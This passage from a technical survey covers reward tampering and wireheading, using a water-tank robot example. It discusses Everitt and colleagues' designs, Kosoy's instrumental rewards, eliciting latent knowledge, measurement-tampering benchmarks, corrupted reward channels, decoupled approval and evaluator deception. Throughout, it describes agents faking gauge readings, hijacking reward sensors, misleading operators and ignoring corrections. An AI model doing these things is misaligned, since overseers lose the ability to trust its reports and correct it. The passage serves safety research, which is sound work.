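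For changes to the reward function, Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. The same trade-off applies to the model. The learning algorithm may determine the outcome without anyone choosing it. They cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may naturally plan for such changes, while Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available action, may naturally ignore them.

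### When the reward function misreads the belief

Under Claim 9, the agent has no incentive to alter its model, but the reward function still has to interpret the model's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may otherwise be able to get reward by entering beliefs that the function misinterprets.

For example, suppose the robot's internal state includes the probability that the tank is full and the probability that the next reading will be "full". The two usually rise and fall together, and the designer mistakenly connects the reward function to the second. The robot then scores 1 for planning to hold the button down. It has not altered its model and still knows that the tank is empty, but its goal is observation-based again.

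The risk is greater when the belief isn't a list of labelled probabilities. Everitt and colleagues allow it to be the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past inputs from step to step. The designer then has to work out how that state represents the water level. They argue that this is possible in principle because an agent that doesn't tamper with its model keeps a stable relation between states and beliefs. But further training could also change this relation, so a designer would have to check the reward function again after each update.

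The belief must also contain the information that the goal needs. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent a fact about the world only if some possible future observation depends on that fact. In Everitt and colleagues' gridworld, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so a model has to keep track of the real diamonds hidden behind them to predict well. If nothing could ever reveal the real diamonds, good prediction would not require tracking them.

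### If the agent has no firm boundary

All of these designs separate the agent from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant object that real agents aren't separate, and they illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can treat himself as unchanging because nothing in the game can reach his mind. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she can modify herself.

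Demski and Garrabrant argue that for an agent like Emmy, the future self "is just another part of the environment." The tank robot's memory tomorrow is then as much a part of the world as the water, and calling it internal doesn't protect it. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) studies agents that can reason about and modify their own parts. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* classifies input tampering as a problem of partial observation, which can arise even for an agent like Alexei. The false note, like tampering with the reward function or reward signal, arises because the agent is part of the world.

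The objection is especially damaging to the privacy assumption. Suppose the robot has pumped once, stores a belief of 0.8 and will take no more readings. An operator watches this number on a screen and fills the tank by hand if the number falls below 0.5. By overwriting 0.8 with 0.1, the robot raises the chance of a full tank from 0.8 to 1. A robot with a state-based goal would do this too, because its present model correctly predicts that the false number will bring more water. It isn't trying to fool itself. Claim 9 doesn't apply, because the stored belief affects the tank through the operator.

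Everitt and colleagues describe a similar failure. If others can see an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The researchers explicitly assume privacy and well-defined action and observation channels in their analysis. They also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep working as agents become more capable.

A state-based goal can do without some of this separation. The robot can include its memory in the hidden state, predict what will happen to that memory, and still count only the water. Its current action can't alter the model used to choose that action, because the model was already in place, so this protection doesn't require isolating the memory.

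But if the robot's memory is part of the world, a goal defined on states can also depend on that memory. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes Hibbard's argument that an agent with a model-based utility won't delude itself. It then points out that some utility functions directly assign high utility to self-delusion, such as one that equals the agent's reward. The designer still has to specify that the goal is about the water, not the robot's record of it.

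The robot must also predict how its actions will affect itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world can't store an accurate, detailed model of that world. Other agents make this harder. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses AIXI, which considers every computable environment but isn't itself computable. If the environment contains another AIXI, the first one doesn't consider the true environment, so guarantees that assume it does no longer apply.

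Xu and Hubinger accept that the boundary is part of the agent's map of the world, not of the world itself. They expect an agent could still function after discovering this, as people did after learning they were made of atoms. They are less confident that it would remain safe, because it might start to treat becoming a different type of agent as another available action.

A reviewer can apply the privacy assumption to a particular system by listing everything that reads the agent's stored beliefs, such as monitoring screens, backups, other agents and the program that selects data for retraining. Each could let a change in the estimate affect the world other than through the agent's intended actions.

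## Tying the goal to the right part of a learned model

A state-based goal about the water needs a variable that represents it. A designer who writes the robot's model by hand can name that variable. But a robot that learns its model from experience ends up with whatever variables help it predict its readings, and none of them is labeled.

### Two explanations of one button

Suppose the tank is empty and the robot finds a button that might fill the tank or might only fake the gauge reading. In either case, the gauge shows "full" whenever the button is down. If the robot assigns probability $q$ to the button filling the tank, pressing it is worth $q$. Pumping is worth 0.6, as before, so a robot scored on water presses the button when $q$ exceeds 0.6.

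Pressing the button and watching the gauge leaves $q$ unchanged, because both explanations predict the same reading. At $q = 0.5$, the robot would pump. If a perfect test first showed it what the button does, it would press in one case and pump in the other, for an expected score of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. The test is therefore worth 0.2. For any $q$, it is worth

$$q + 0.6(1-q) - \max(q,\,0.6),$$

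which peaks at 0.24 when $q$ is 0.6 and falls to 0.06 when $q$ is 0.9. A robot that is already confident has little reason to check.

The test has to use a channel that the button doesn't affect, such as a scale under the tank. The gauge also works if the robot releases the button before reading it, as in the earlier plan for testing an unlabelled button. Because the gauge is wrong one time in ten, this plan is worth 0.76 instead of 0.8.

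The robot in this example has the right goal but lacks a fact about the world. A robot could also know all the facts and still have its goal tied to the wrong variable. Suppose its learned model contains both the water and a float. The gauge shows the float's position, which matches the water nine times in ten. The robot knows that the button lifts the float without adding water. If the designer has mistaken the float variable for the water, pressing is worth 1 and pumping is worth 0.54, the same as for a robot scored on its readings. The goal is still formally state-based, since the float is part of the hidden state. A scale under the tank wouldn't help, because the robot has no false belief to correct.

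### Matching a description to the model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows about the environment in advance. A designer who knows it completely, as in chess, can program the model and write the goal in the model's terms. A designer who knows nothing about it can't define a goal on the model. Hibbard argues that other kinds of goal are no easier to define in that case, because a goal on observations requires some idea of what the observations mean, and relying on rewards from the environment assumes that those rewards reflect what the agent should do.

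The physical world falls between these extremes, because designers know a good deal about it but can't program a complete model. For this case, Hibbard writes the goal as a specification. Once the agent has learned a model, an algorithm matches the specification to some structure in it. The specification can contain text, images, sounds, tables of numbers or mathematical descriptions. For a goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the designer might supply his name, address and photographs, and the algorithm would have to find both the man and his health in the model. Hibbard thinks people do something similar when they learn about the world and attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers.

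He doesn't explain how the matching works. He assumes that the utility function includes an algorithm for it, and proves that the agent can compute its utility in finite time if that algorithm always halts. The proof allows the algorithm to halt without finding a match, and doesn't show that any match the algorithm finds is the right one.

If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. Several variables may also match. The description "the quantity that the gauge shows" fits the float at least as well as the water. Adding "and that makes the tank heavier" rules out the float, but a variable for the total weight of the tank's contents would still fit. A robot with that goal could fill the tank with sand. Hibbard also notes that the match may change as the agent learns, but he gives no rule for what should then happen to the goal.

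### When the model itself changes

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) studies this last problem. An agent's ontology is the set of states and things in its model. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its original goal may have no definite meaning in the new one, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving it.

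For example, suppose the float has always followed the water exactly, so the robot's first model has one variable, "full" or "empty", that explains the gauge. Then the robot discovers the button and switches to a model with separate variables for the water and the float:

| Water | Float | Score under the old goal |
|---|---|---|
| In the tank | Up | 1 |
| None | Down | 0 |
| None | Up | Not defined |
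| In the tank | Down | Not defined |

Pressing the button leads to the third row. The old variable could have represented either the water or the float, since both fit everything the robot had seen when the designer wrote the goal. The two interpretations differ only in the rows that the old goal leaves undefined.

### Goals defined by experiments

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, defines a goal in terms of the agent's actions and observations, which all the models share, so the goal doesn't have to be translated from one model to another. Her agent doesn't perceive its reward but can estimate it by an experiment, which may take a lot of resources. She compares the agent to Alice, who donates to a malaria charity and usually can't see the result.

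Kosoy first shows why it can be impossible for an agent to learn to maximize a reward that depends on hidden states. In her example, the agent should always take the first action under one hypothesis about the world, and always take the second under the other. The observations are the same in either case, so no amount of data favours one hypothesis. The agent therefore can't learn what to do, even though it knows the reward function and no mistake is irreversible.

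A tank with two valves and no gauge would have the same problem. One valve keeps the tank full and the other keeps it empty. A robot that gives each valve a probability of 0.5 earns 0.5 per step on average, while a robot that knows the right valve earns 1. This difference is called regret, which measures how much worse an agent does than one that knew the true environment from the start. Without a gauge, the robot can never reduce this difference.

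A designer could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's history, which is how the state-based goal became a goal on histories. This keeps the agent's expected total reward the same but reduces the calculated regret to zero, even though the robot still doesn't know which valve to use. Each valve now gives 0.5 whether or not it is the right one, so an agent that knew the right valve would also score 0.5.

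Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every way the agent might act. If no experiment can distinguish two hidden states, they count as the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward function gives each of these states a number. It has to be continuous, and it has to treat mixtures as averages:

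$$R\big(p\,x + (1-p)\,y\big) = p\,R(x) + (1-p)\,R(y).$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are instrumental states, and $p\,x + (1-p)\,y$ is the state whose forecasts are a mixture of theirs. No experiment can distinguish this state from a lottery that gives $x$ with probability $p$ and $y$ otherwise, so its reward must equal the lottery's expected reward.

Kosoy proves that every instrumental reward function has an experiment that estimates it. The experiment is a policy that stops with probability 1 in any environment, together with a bounded score for the record it produces. The expected score equals the reward for the state the world was in when the experiment began, so the estimate is unbiased, though a single run may be far off. She also proves that every such experiment defines an instrumental reward function.

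For the tank, one gauge reading with the button released is enough. If a "full" reading scores 1.125 and an "empty" reading scores −0.125, the expected score is $0.9 \times 1.125 - 0.1 \times 0.125 = 1$ when the tank is full and $0.1 \times 1.125 - 0.9 \times 0.125 = 0$ when it is empty. With the button held down, the gauge reads "full" in both cases, so no choice of scores can distinguish the two. If the button is down at the start, the experiment has to include releasing it.

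An experiment can destroy what it measures. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants paperclips and has a closed box containing scrap metal, mechanical manipulators and mice that wreak havoc. Levers on the outside control the manipulators, and sounds from inside give only hints about what is happening. Opening a shutter shows the metal but makes the manipulators move chaotically, which ruins the metal's shape. The agent should open the shutter occasionally to learn which lever movements work, but keep it closed most of the time, even though it then can't see its paperclips. An agent rewarded only for seeing paperclips would have to open the shutter and ruin them.

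Kosoy also proves a limit on regret for agents that learn a reward in this way. The limit applies when the agent can see the state but doesn't know how the reward depends on it. In her example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by sight but has to experiment to find out which is heavier. Her algorithm alternates between acting for a while on one hypothesis, drawn at random according to its current beliefs, and running the experiment that estimates the reward.

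The result assumes that no mistake is irreversible and that the expected length of the experiment is bounded. It describes how regret behaves as the agent becomes increasingly patient, and Kosoy warns that terms negligible in that limit might be significant in practice. She left hidden states for later work, so the result doesn't cover the tank.

### Goals that no experiment can measure

The drawback of this approach is that it excludes goals about things the agent could never observe. Alice can value people in Africa, whose well-being she could measure, but not a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no observable difference.

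Some of the excluded goals are more reasonable. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. If its observations after its destruction are always the same, all the futures in which it is destroyed form one instrumental state, so they must have the same reward whether or not the person survives. One repair she suggests is to model the destroyed robot as a ghost that still observes the world but can't affect it, though she considers this fragile. Another is to drop the requirement that the agent can learn its reward. A third is to have an outside adviser guide the robot through irreversible decisions.

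An irreversible fake creates a similar problem. Suppose the button jams the gauge at "full" forever and the robot has no other sensor. Once the robot presses it, no experiment can distinguish a full tank from an empty one, so "jammed" is a single instrumental state with a single reward. If that reward is above 0.6, a robot with an empty tank will jam the gauge instead of pumping.

If the gauge is otherwise perfect and the tank never leaks, the designer can't choose a lower reward for "jammed". A full tank then gives "full" readings forever, whatever the robot does, just as a jammed gauge does. "Full" and "jammed" are therefore the same instrumental state, and both must score 1. Adding a scale that the button can't affect would make them different states.

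Without a scale, the designer could use what Kosoy calls semi-instrumental rewards, a wider class that can also depend on the agent's history. The history would show that the robot had jammed the gauge, so the reward could be low. Baisero and Amato's corridor agent could have such a goal too, because the places it has visited show whether it is carrying a load. The agent has to keep its whole history, because it might otherwise never be able to estimate the reward again. Kosoy thinks the narrower class is a better model of goal-directed behaviour, because a suitable reward on histories can make any behaviour optimal.

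A designer will often start with a reward defined in one model and then has to extend it to every instrumental state. De Blanc suggests a way to carry a reward from one model to another. Kosoy replies that she doesn't know whether the result satisfies the condition on mixtures, and sees no reason why it should. One of her suggestions is to choose the extension with the shortest description, but she leaves this for future research. In the tank example, this rule could select the wrong goal, because "take a reading and check whether it is 'full'" is a very short description.

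### A reporter for the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) start with an AI system that already has a good model and ask how people can find out what it knows.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose video that model rates highest. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can get a high rating. But the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast what the camera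 would show.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might fool the sensors, and owners would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system. They propose instead to train a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, for example when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The researchers hope it will then answer correctly in harder cases.

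To test this plan, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

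- The **direct translator** calculates the human's variables from the predictor's. It finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether that point is inside the vault.
- The **human simulator** takes the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

In every training case, the person's conclusion is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and training can't distinguish them. But when tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people labeling the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it makes the same mistakes.

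Suppose an inspector training a reporter for the robot doesn't know about the tank's button. She would believe a faked "full" reading, so a goal based on the human simulator's answers would reward the robot for pressing the button.

One objection is that real neural networks don't contain tidy Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues reply that some predictor might reason this way at least some of the time, and they want a training method that works in the worst case. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honest reporting easier. Their example shows only that the method can fail, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would produce.

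*ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. John Wentworth's closely related "pointers problem" is that what people want depends on variables in their own models of the world, and an AI's model may contain nothing that matches them. One possible reply, based on the direct translator, is that the AI's model only needs enough information to calculate the person's variable. For example, a model that tracks every water molecule needs no variable for whether a tank is "full", because counting the molecules in the tank is enough. This doesn't help when the variable corresponds to nothing in the world or when nobody knows the right calculation.

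The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a prize contest for proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that earned an honourable mention. The strategy compares a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The observations are identical, so the human simulator gives the same answers in both. The strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But a reporter could also respond to some irrelevant difference between the worlds, so different answers alone don't show that it is tracking the diamond.

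### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, based a test for language models on the vault. Each example has several measurements of one outcome. In "trusted" examples, the measurements always match the outcome. In "untrusted" ones, all the measurements may indicate success when the outcome was a failure. A detector can learn from the text and the measurements but has no access to the true outcome of an untrusted example.

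Each example in the diamond data set is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list containing a diamond. The measurements are the shine, the hardness and the printed contents of the vault. In one fake success, the protector's code alters the functions that report the shine and the contents, and the robber's code then replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness.

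Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would give 0.5. They used a model trained on the true outcomes as a ceiling.

| Data set | Outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
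| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target, according to GPT-4 | GPT-4's predictions of three checks by an auditor | Probing methods beat the baselines but stayed far below the ceiling |
| Text properties | The last condition in a list applies to a text | Three traits of the text after a model has revised it | Two probing methods beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Results of test cases | Simple baselines beat the more elaborate methods |

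Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method comes close to the ceiling on the diamond data set and in another that four methods do, so it is unclear how close the methods came.

The method that did best on the stories looks for signs of tampering. If some measurements indicate success and others don't, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones. They then applied it to cases where every measurement indicated success. For the tank, the probe would learn what tampering looks like from cases where the gauge was jammed but the scale still worked, then look for the same signs when both indicate a full tank. The method requires some tampering attempts to fail visibly, and the text and programming data sets contain no failed attempts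 that leave strong evidence.

The stories also provide evidence against training a reporter only on easy cases. Some probes trained on the easy, trusted stories scored well below 0.5 on the hard ones, which means they usually ranked fake successes above real ones.

The benchmarks use fixed examples in which the researchers created the mismatches themselves, rather than an AI system that had learned to tamper. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

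*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by the Alignment Research Center, describes a later approach to the same problem. The aim is to tell whether the predictor predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault or that someone will tamper with the cameras, by looking for unusual mechanisms behind its predictions. If this worked, a designer might be able to detect tampering without first finding the variable for the diamond.

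### New results in 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable value under the agent's own model. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather using a station's measurements. If the AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind", an honest answer about the wind relies on the station's other measurements and on how windy the place usually is.

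The theorem concerns an evaluator who never makes a mistake during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an agent that gives the answers the evaluator would accept, instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator.

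With a perfect evaluator, the theorem shows only that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is. It doesn't apply to training methods that favour honest agents on some other basis, such as their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback on those workings.

They also assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. In the tank example, the designer would already know which variable represents the water. The agent could still learn to report what the designer would believe about the water. They point out that without this assumption, it is hard even to define an honest answer to a question about something missing from the agent's model.

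In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to influence what a model learns from imperfect feedback. They add a description of the evaluator to each training example, and when the model is in use they describe a better evaluator than any it was trained with.

In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on political texts written from four partisan viewpoints and labelled each text with its viewpoint. When they then asked for "unbiased" answers, the model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop caused by the biased texts. The automated grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training texts, so the researchers treat the result as only an indication.

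In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and it received some reward for agreeing with wrong answers. The label stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the label described a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The results varied widely, and in three of the nine training runs the method failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

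Neither experiment involved a tampered sensor. To use the method on the tank, a designer would label each training example with how well the evaluator could see the water. The robot would then have to answer as it would for an evaluator who could always see the water, although it had never trained with one.

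## Learning the goal from feedback that may be false

Designers often can't write a goal down, so the agent has to infer it from rewards or ratings. Suppose the tank robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to its operator wanting the tank full and 0.2 to her wanting it empty. After each action, the operator looks into the tank and sends a reward of 1 if she is satisfied and 0 if she isn't. The tank is empty, and pumping carries a penalty of 0.2 and works with probability 0.8. A button makes the robot's receiver show 1 whatever the operator sends.

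A robot that maximises the reward it receives will press the button. A robot that uses the reward only as evidence of what the operator wants can press it too, although this design might seem safer.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter model this situation with a distortion between the true reward and the agent. A person with the true utility function $u^*$ sees the state $s$ and sends the reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent receives

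$$r = d_s(\check r).$$

The distortion $d_s$ depends on the state because the state includes the receiver's condition. An intact receiver leaves the reward unchanged, while the tank's button turns every reward into 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. One, $B$, predicts which state an action will lead to and which reward the agent will receive there. The other, $C$, describes the goal. It assigns each possible utility function $u$ a probability $C(u)$, which implies a probability for each reward that the person might send in a given state:

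$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u:\,u(s)=r} C(u).$$

When a reward arrives, the agent rules out every goal that would have given a different reward in that state. It rates an action by how well the resulting state would satisfy the remaining goals.

This does not improve the tank robot's choice. If it presses the button, it will see an empty tank and a reward of 1. Only the goal "empty" gives an empty tank a reward of 1, so the robot would conclude that the operator wanted an empty tank. It therefore rates pressing at 1, pumping at $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.48$, and waiting at 0.2, so it presses the button. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always rates actions exactly as a reward maximiser does, because every goal still possible after a reward of $r$ gives the state a value of $r$.

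Their solution is to restrict the actions that the agent may consider. An action is allowed only if, for every state it might lead to and every reward,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

If the robot presses the button, the probability of a reward of 1 is 1 under $B$ but only 0.2 under $C$. This difference rules out pressing. Pumping and waiting both pass the test, and the robot pumps. The agent only has to compare two of its own probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or find the receiver's condition in the agent's model.

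For every allowed action, the agent's expected belief about the goal after the reward equals its present belief. The tank robot's belief about the water has the same property when its memory works properly. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you that there is milk, but seeing milk should. The value of an allowed action then simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

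which doesn't contain the received reward at all.

A designer could program this last formula directly, but over several steps the agent would then judge its future by its current beliefs about the goal. This would give it a reason to avoid learning, so that its later selves kept pursuing the same mixture of goals. The restricted agent doesn't have this reason because it judges the future by what it will have learned.

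Everitt and Hutter tested the restriction in a small simulation with five ordinary states and four conditions of the reward sensor. The reward maximiser always chose the condition that faked the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an intact sensor.

The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires $B$ and $C$ to agree exactly whenever the receiver is intact, so the designer has to find a prior over goals that matches the agent's predictions. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating this prior from a few states in which the designer is sure that nobody has tampered. In their simulation, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of ten goals. If the match is only approximate, the restriction, applied strictly, would also forbid honest actions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how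 well the method works in that case.

The restriction also doesn't rule out distortions that leave the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the robot gives "full" and "empty" a probability of 0.5 each, and one of its actions causes a fault in the receiver that swaps 0 and 1. A reward of 1 still has a probability of 0.5, so the restriction allows the action, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the operator wants. Everitt and Hutter argue that the agent has no incentive to cause such a fault, and they assume that such faults don't happen by accident.

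### What no agent can learn from corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how much an agent can learn if it doesn't know which rewards are false. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. In one example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. In another, a hypothetical house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. Errors like these don't average out as random noise does.

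If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every world. The proof pairs each world with an opposite one in which a true reward of $x$ becomes $1-x$, and a different pattern of corruption produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in one, it earns $t - G$ in the other. The worst-case regret of any agent is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The house robot might suspect that the shower's reward is false, but the reward for baking cakes could be the false one instead.

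Milder assumptions don't always help. The researchers assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They can still construct a set of worlds in which an agent that maximises expected *true* reward does almost as badly as possible. The agent explores, then stays in the state that seems best given its observations. In another world with the same observations, that state has the lowest true reward.

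This is a worst-case result. An agent that correctly considers the bad world very unlikely can still do well on average. But its designer has to supply that probability, because the agent's observations fit both worlds equally well.

### Feedback on a state, given from elsewhere

The house robot's problem is that it learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken. With what the 2017 paper calls decoupled feedback, an agent in one state can receive the reward for another. The paper gives an example with two states, in which each true reward is 0 or 1 and at most one state corrupts the feedback that the agent receives there:

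| Feedback | Received in state 1 | Received in state 2 | Possible true rewards for states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. If up to three states may be corrupt, observing each reward from seven states is enough, because at least four of the seven reports will be correct and the agent can go with the majority. Its average regret per step then falls towards zero.

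Decoupled feedback can come from stories that describe good and bad outcomes, from watching a person's choices, or from occasional careful evaluations by a person. The tank's operator could rate the state "tank empty, button pressed" while the button is up and the receiver works.

The result assumes that the corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the feedback, as it does with a jammed receiver. This assumption fails if the operator doesn't know about the button, because she would give a high rating to "gauge reads full, button pressed" wherever the robot asked her, and the mistaken rating would win every vote.

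Everitt and colleagues also suggest a remedy that doesn't need decoupled feedback. The agent can choose at random among highly rated states instead of always taking the top one. For example, if 100 states have high observed rewards and two of them are corrupt, the agent will pick a corrupt state 2% of the time. This helps only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### Decoupled approval

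*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be. It then uses the answer to make the action it asked about more or less likely in future.

Suppose the supervisor would honestly rate pumping 0.6 and pressing or waiting 0, but every answer that arrives while the button is down reads 1. In ordinary training, pressing gets a rating of 1 and beats pumping. Now suppose the robot takes one action and asks about another, and currently presses on 10% of steps. The average answer is then $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.64$ for pumping and $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for pressing. Training still favours pumping, because a press is equally likely to coincide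 with either question and makes the answer 1 in both cases.

This works only if the faked answer is the same for every question. If the robot could install a program that approved of pressing the button and disapproved of everything else, training would again favour pressing it. The supervisor must also foresee what the button does, because they have to judge an action before seeing its results.

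### Inferring the goal directly

The 2016 restriction is needed because the agent takes the received reward at face value when it updates its beliefs about the goal. Everitt and Hutter considered a simpler design, in which the agent maximises the reward that the person sent, using a model of how the received reward depends on it. They thought this would probably solve the problem, but feared that the model would be too hard to specify.

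In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse this kind of design, which they call "direct learning". The agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact about the world and learns about it from what the user provides, such as ratings, instructions or demonstrations. The agent can't change the intended reward function, so tampering with the user's messages would only deprive the agent of information.

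The paper illustrates this with another version of its rocks-and-diamonds game. At first, the agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, she corrects the function to reward diamonds and penalise rocks. Two other tiles let the agent change these rewards itself. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets both rewards to their maximum and collects rocks as well as diamonds. A direct learning agent that trusts the user visits her as soon as possible, learns that she wants diamonds, and collects them.

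Everitt and colleagues show that a direct learning agent can have only one reason to influence the user's data, which is to make it more informative about the goal. This result assumes that the data affects the world only through the agent's actions, that the data reveals nothing about how the world works, and that the intended reward does not depend on the data. Even then, the agent can cause harm by seeking information, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user.

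The main difficulty is specifying how the user's messages relate to what she wants. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this relation from experience, and the designer has to supply it. Suppose the robot gives "empty" a probability of 0.2, and its designer assumed that the operator's messages are right nine times in ten. The message "leave it empty" then raises the probability to $0.18/0.26$, or 0.69. If the message is a forgery and the designer's formula allows for that, the probability should stay at 0.2. A common formula assumes that the user pursues her goal more or less rationally, but messages the agent has tampered with needn't follow that pattern.

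The wrong formula can also make the agent ignore real corrections, because the agent won't learn from a message it judges uninformative.

### Asking what the feedback would have been

Everitt and colleagues' other design avoids this formula. The designer chooses a safe policy that should have little influence on the user. The agent then predicts which reward function the user would have given it under that policy, and optimises that function even when its actual behaviour differs from the policy. In the game, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects reward functions can predict that she would have chosen diamonds. The agent would gain nothing by changing the payments itself, because it wouldn't have changed them under the safe policy.

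Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual, which rewarded the concert robot as if it had checked every ID, uses the same idea. It assumes that the agent can learn how the user responds and that she responds the same way in the real and imagined cases.

The drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Suppose the tank robot's safe policy is to wait beside the tank. When the robot runs the pump, the operator notices a leak and tells it to stop. She wouldn't have seen the leak if the robot had waited, so the robot disregards her instruction.

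Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either design with an agent that ignores future changes to its learning process when it plans, and so has no reason to resist them. If the predictions cause problems, the user can switch the agent to its current reward function and correct that function by hand.

### An evaluator who may be mistaken

So far, the person giving the rewards has seen the true state. In *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, Cohen describes an agent whose evaluator is also uncertain about the state. The agent and the evaluator see the same actions, observations and rewards. The agent doesn't know the evaluator's utility function or what he initially believed about the world. It assumes that he updates his beliefs by Bayes's rule, draws a possible history of the world at random from those beliefs, and gives the reward that his utility function assigns to that history.

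The agent tries to maximise the utility that the evaluator assigns to the true states. Cohen conjectures that the agent won't try to deceive the evaluator, because a better-informed evaluator gives rewards that reveal more about what the evaluator wants.

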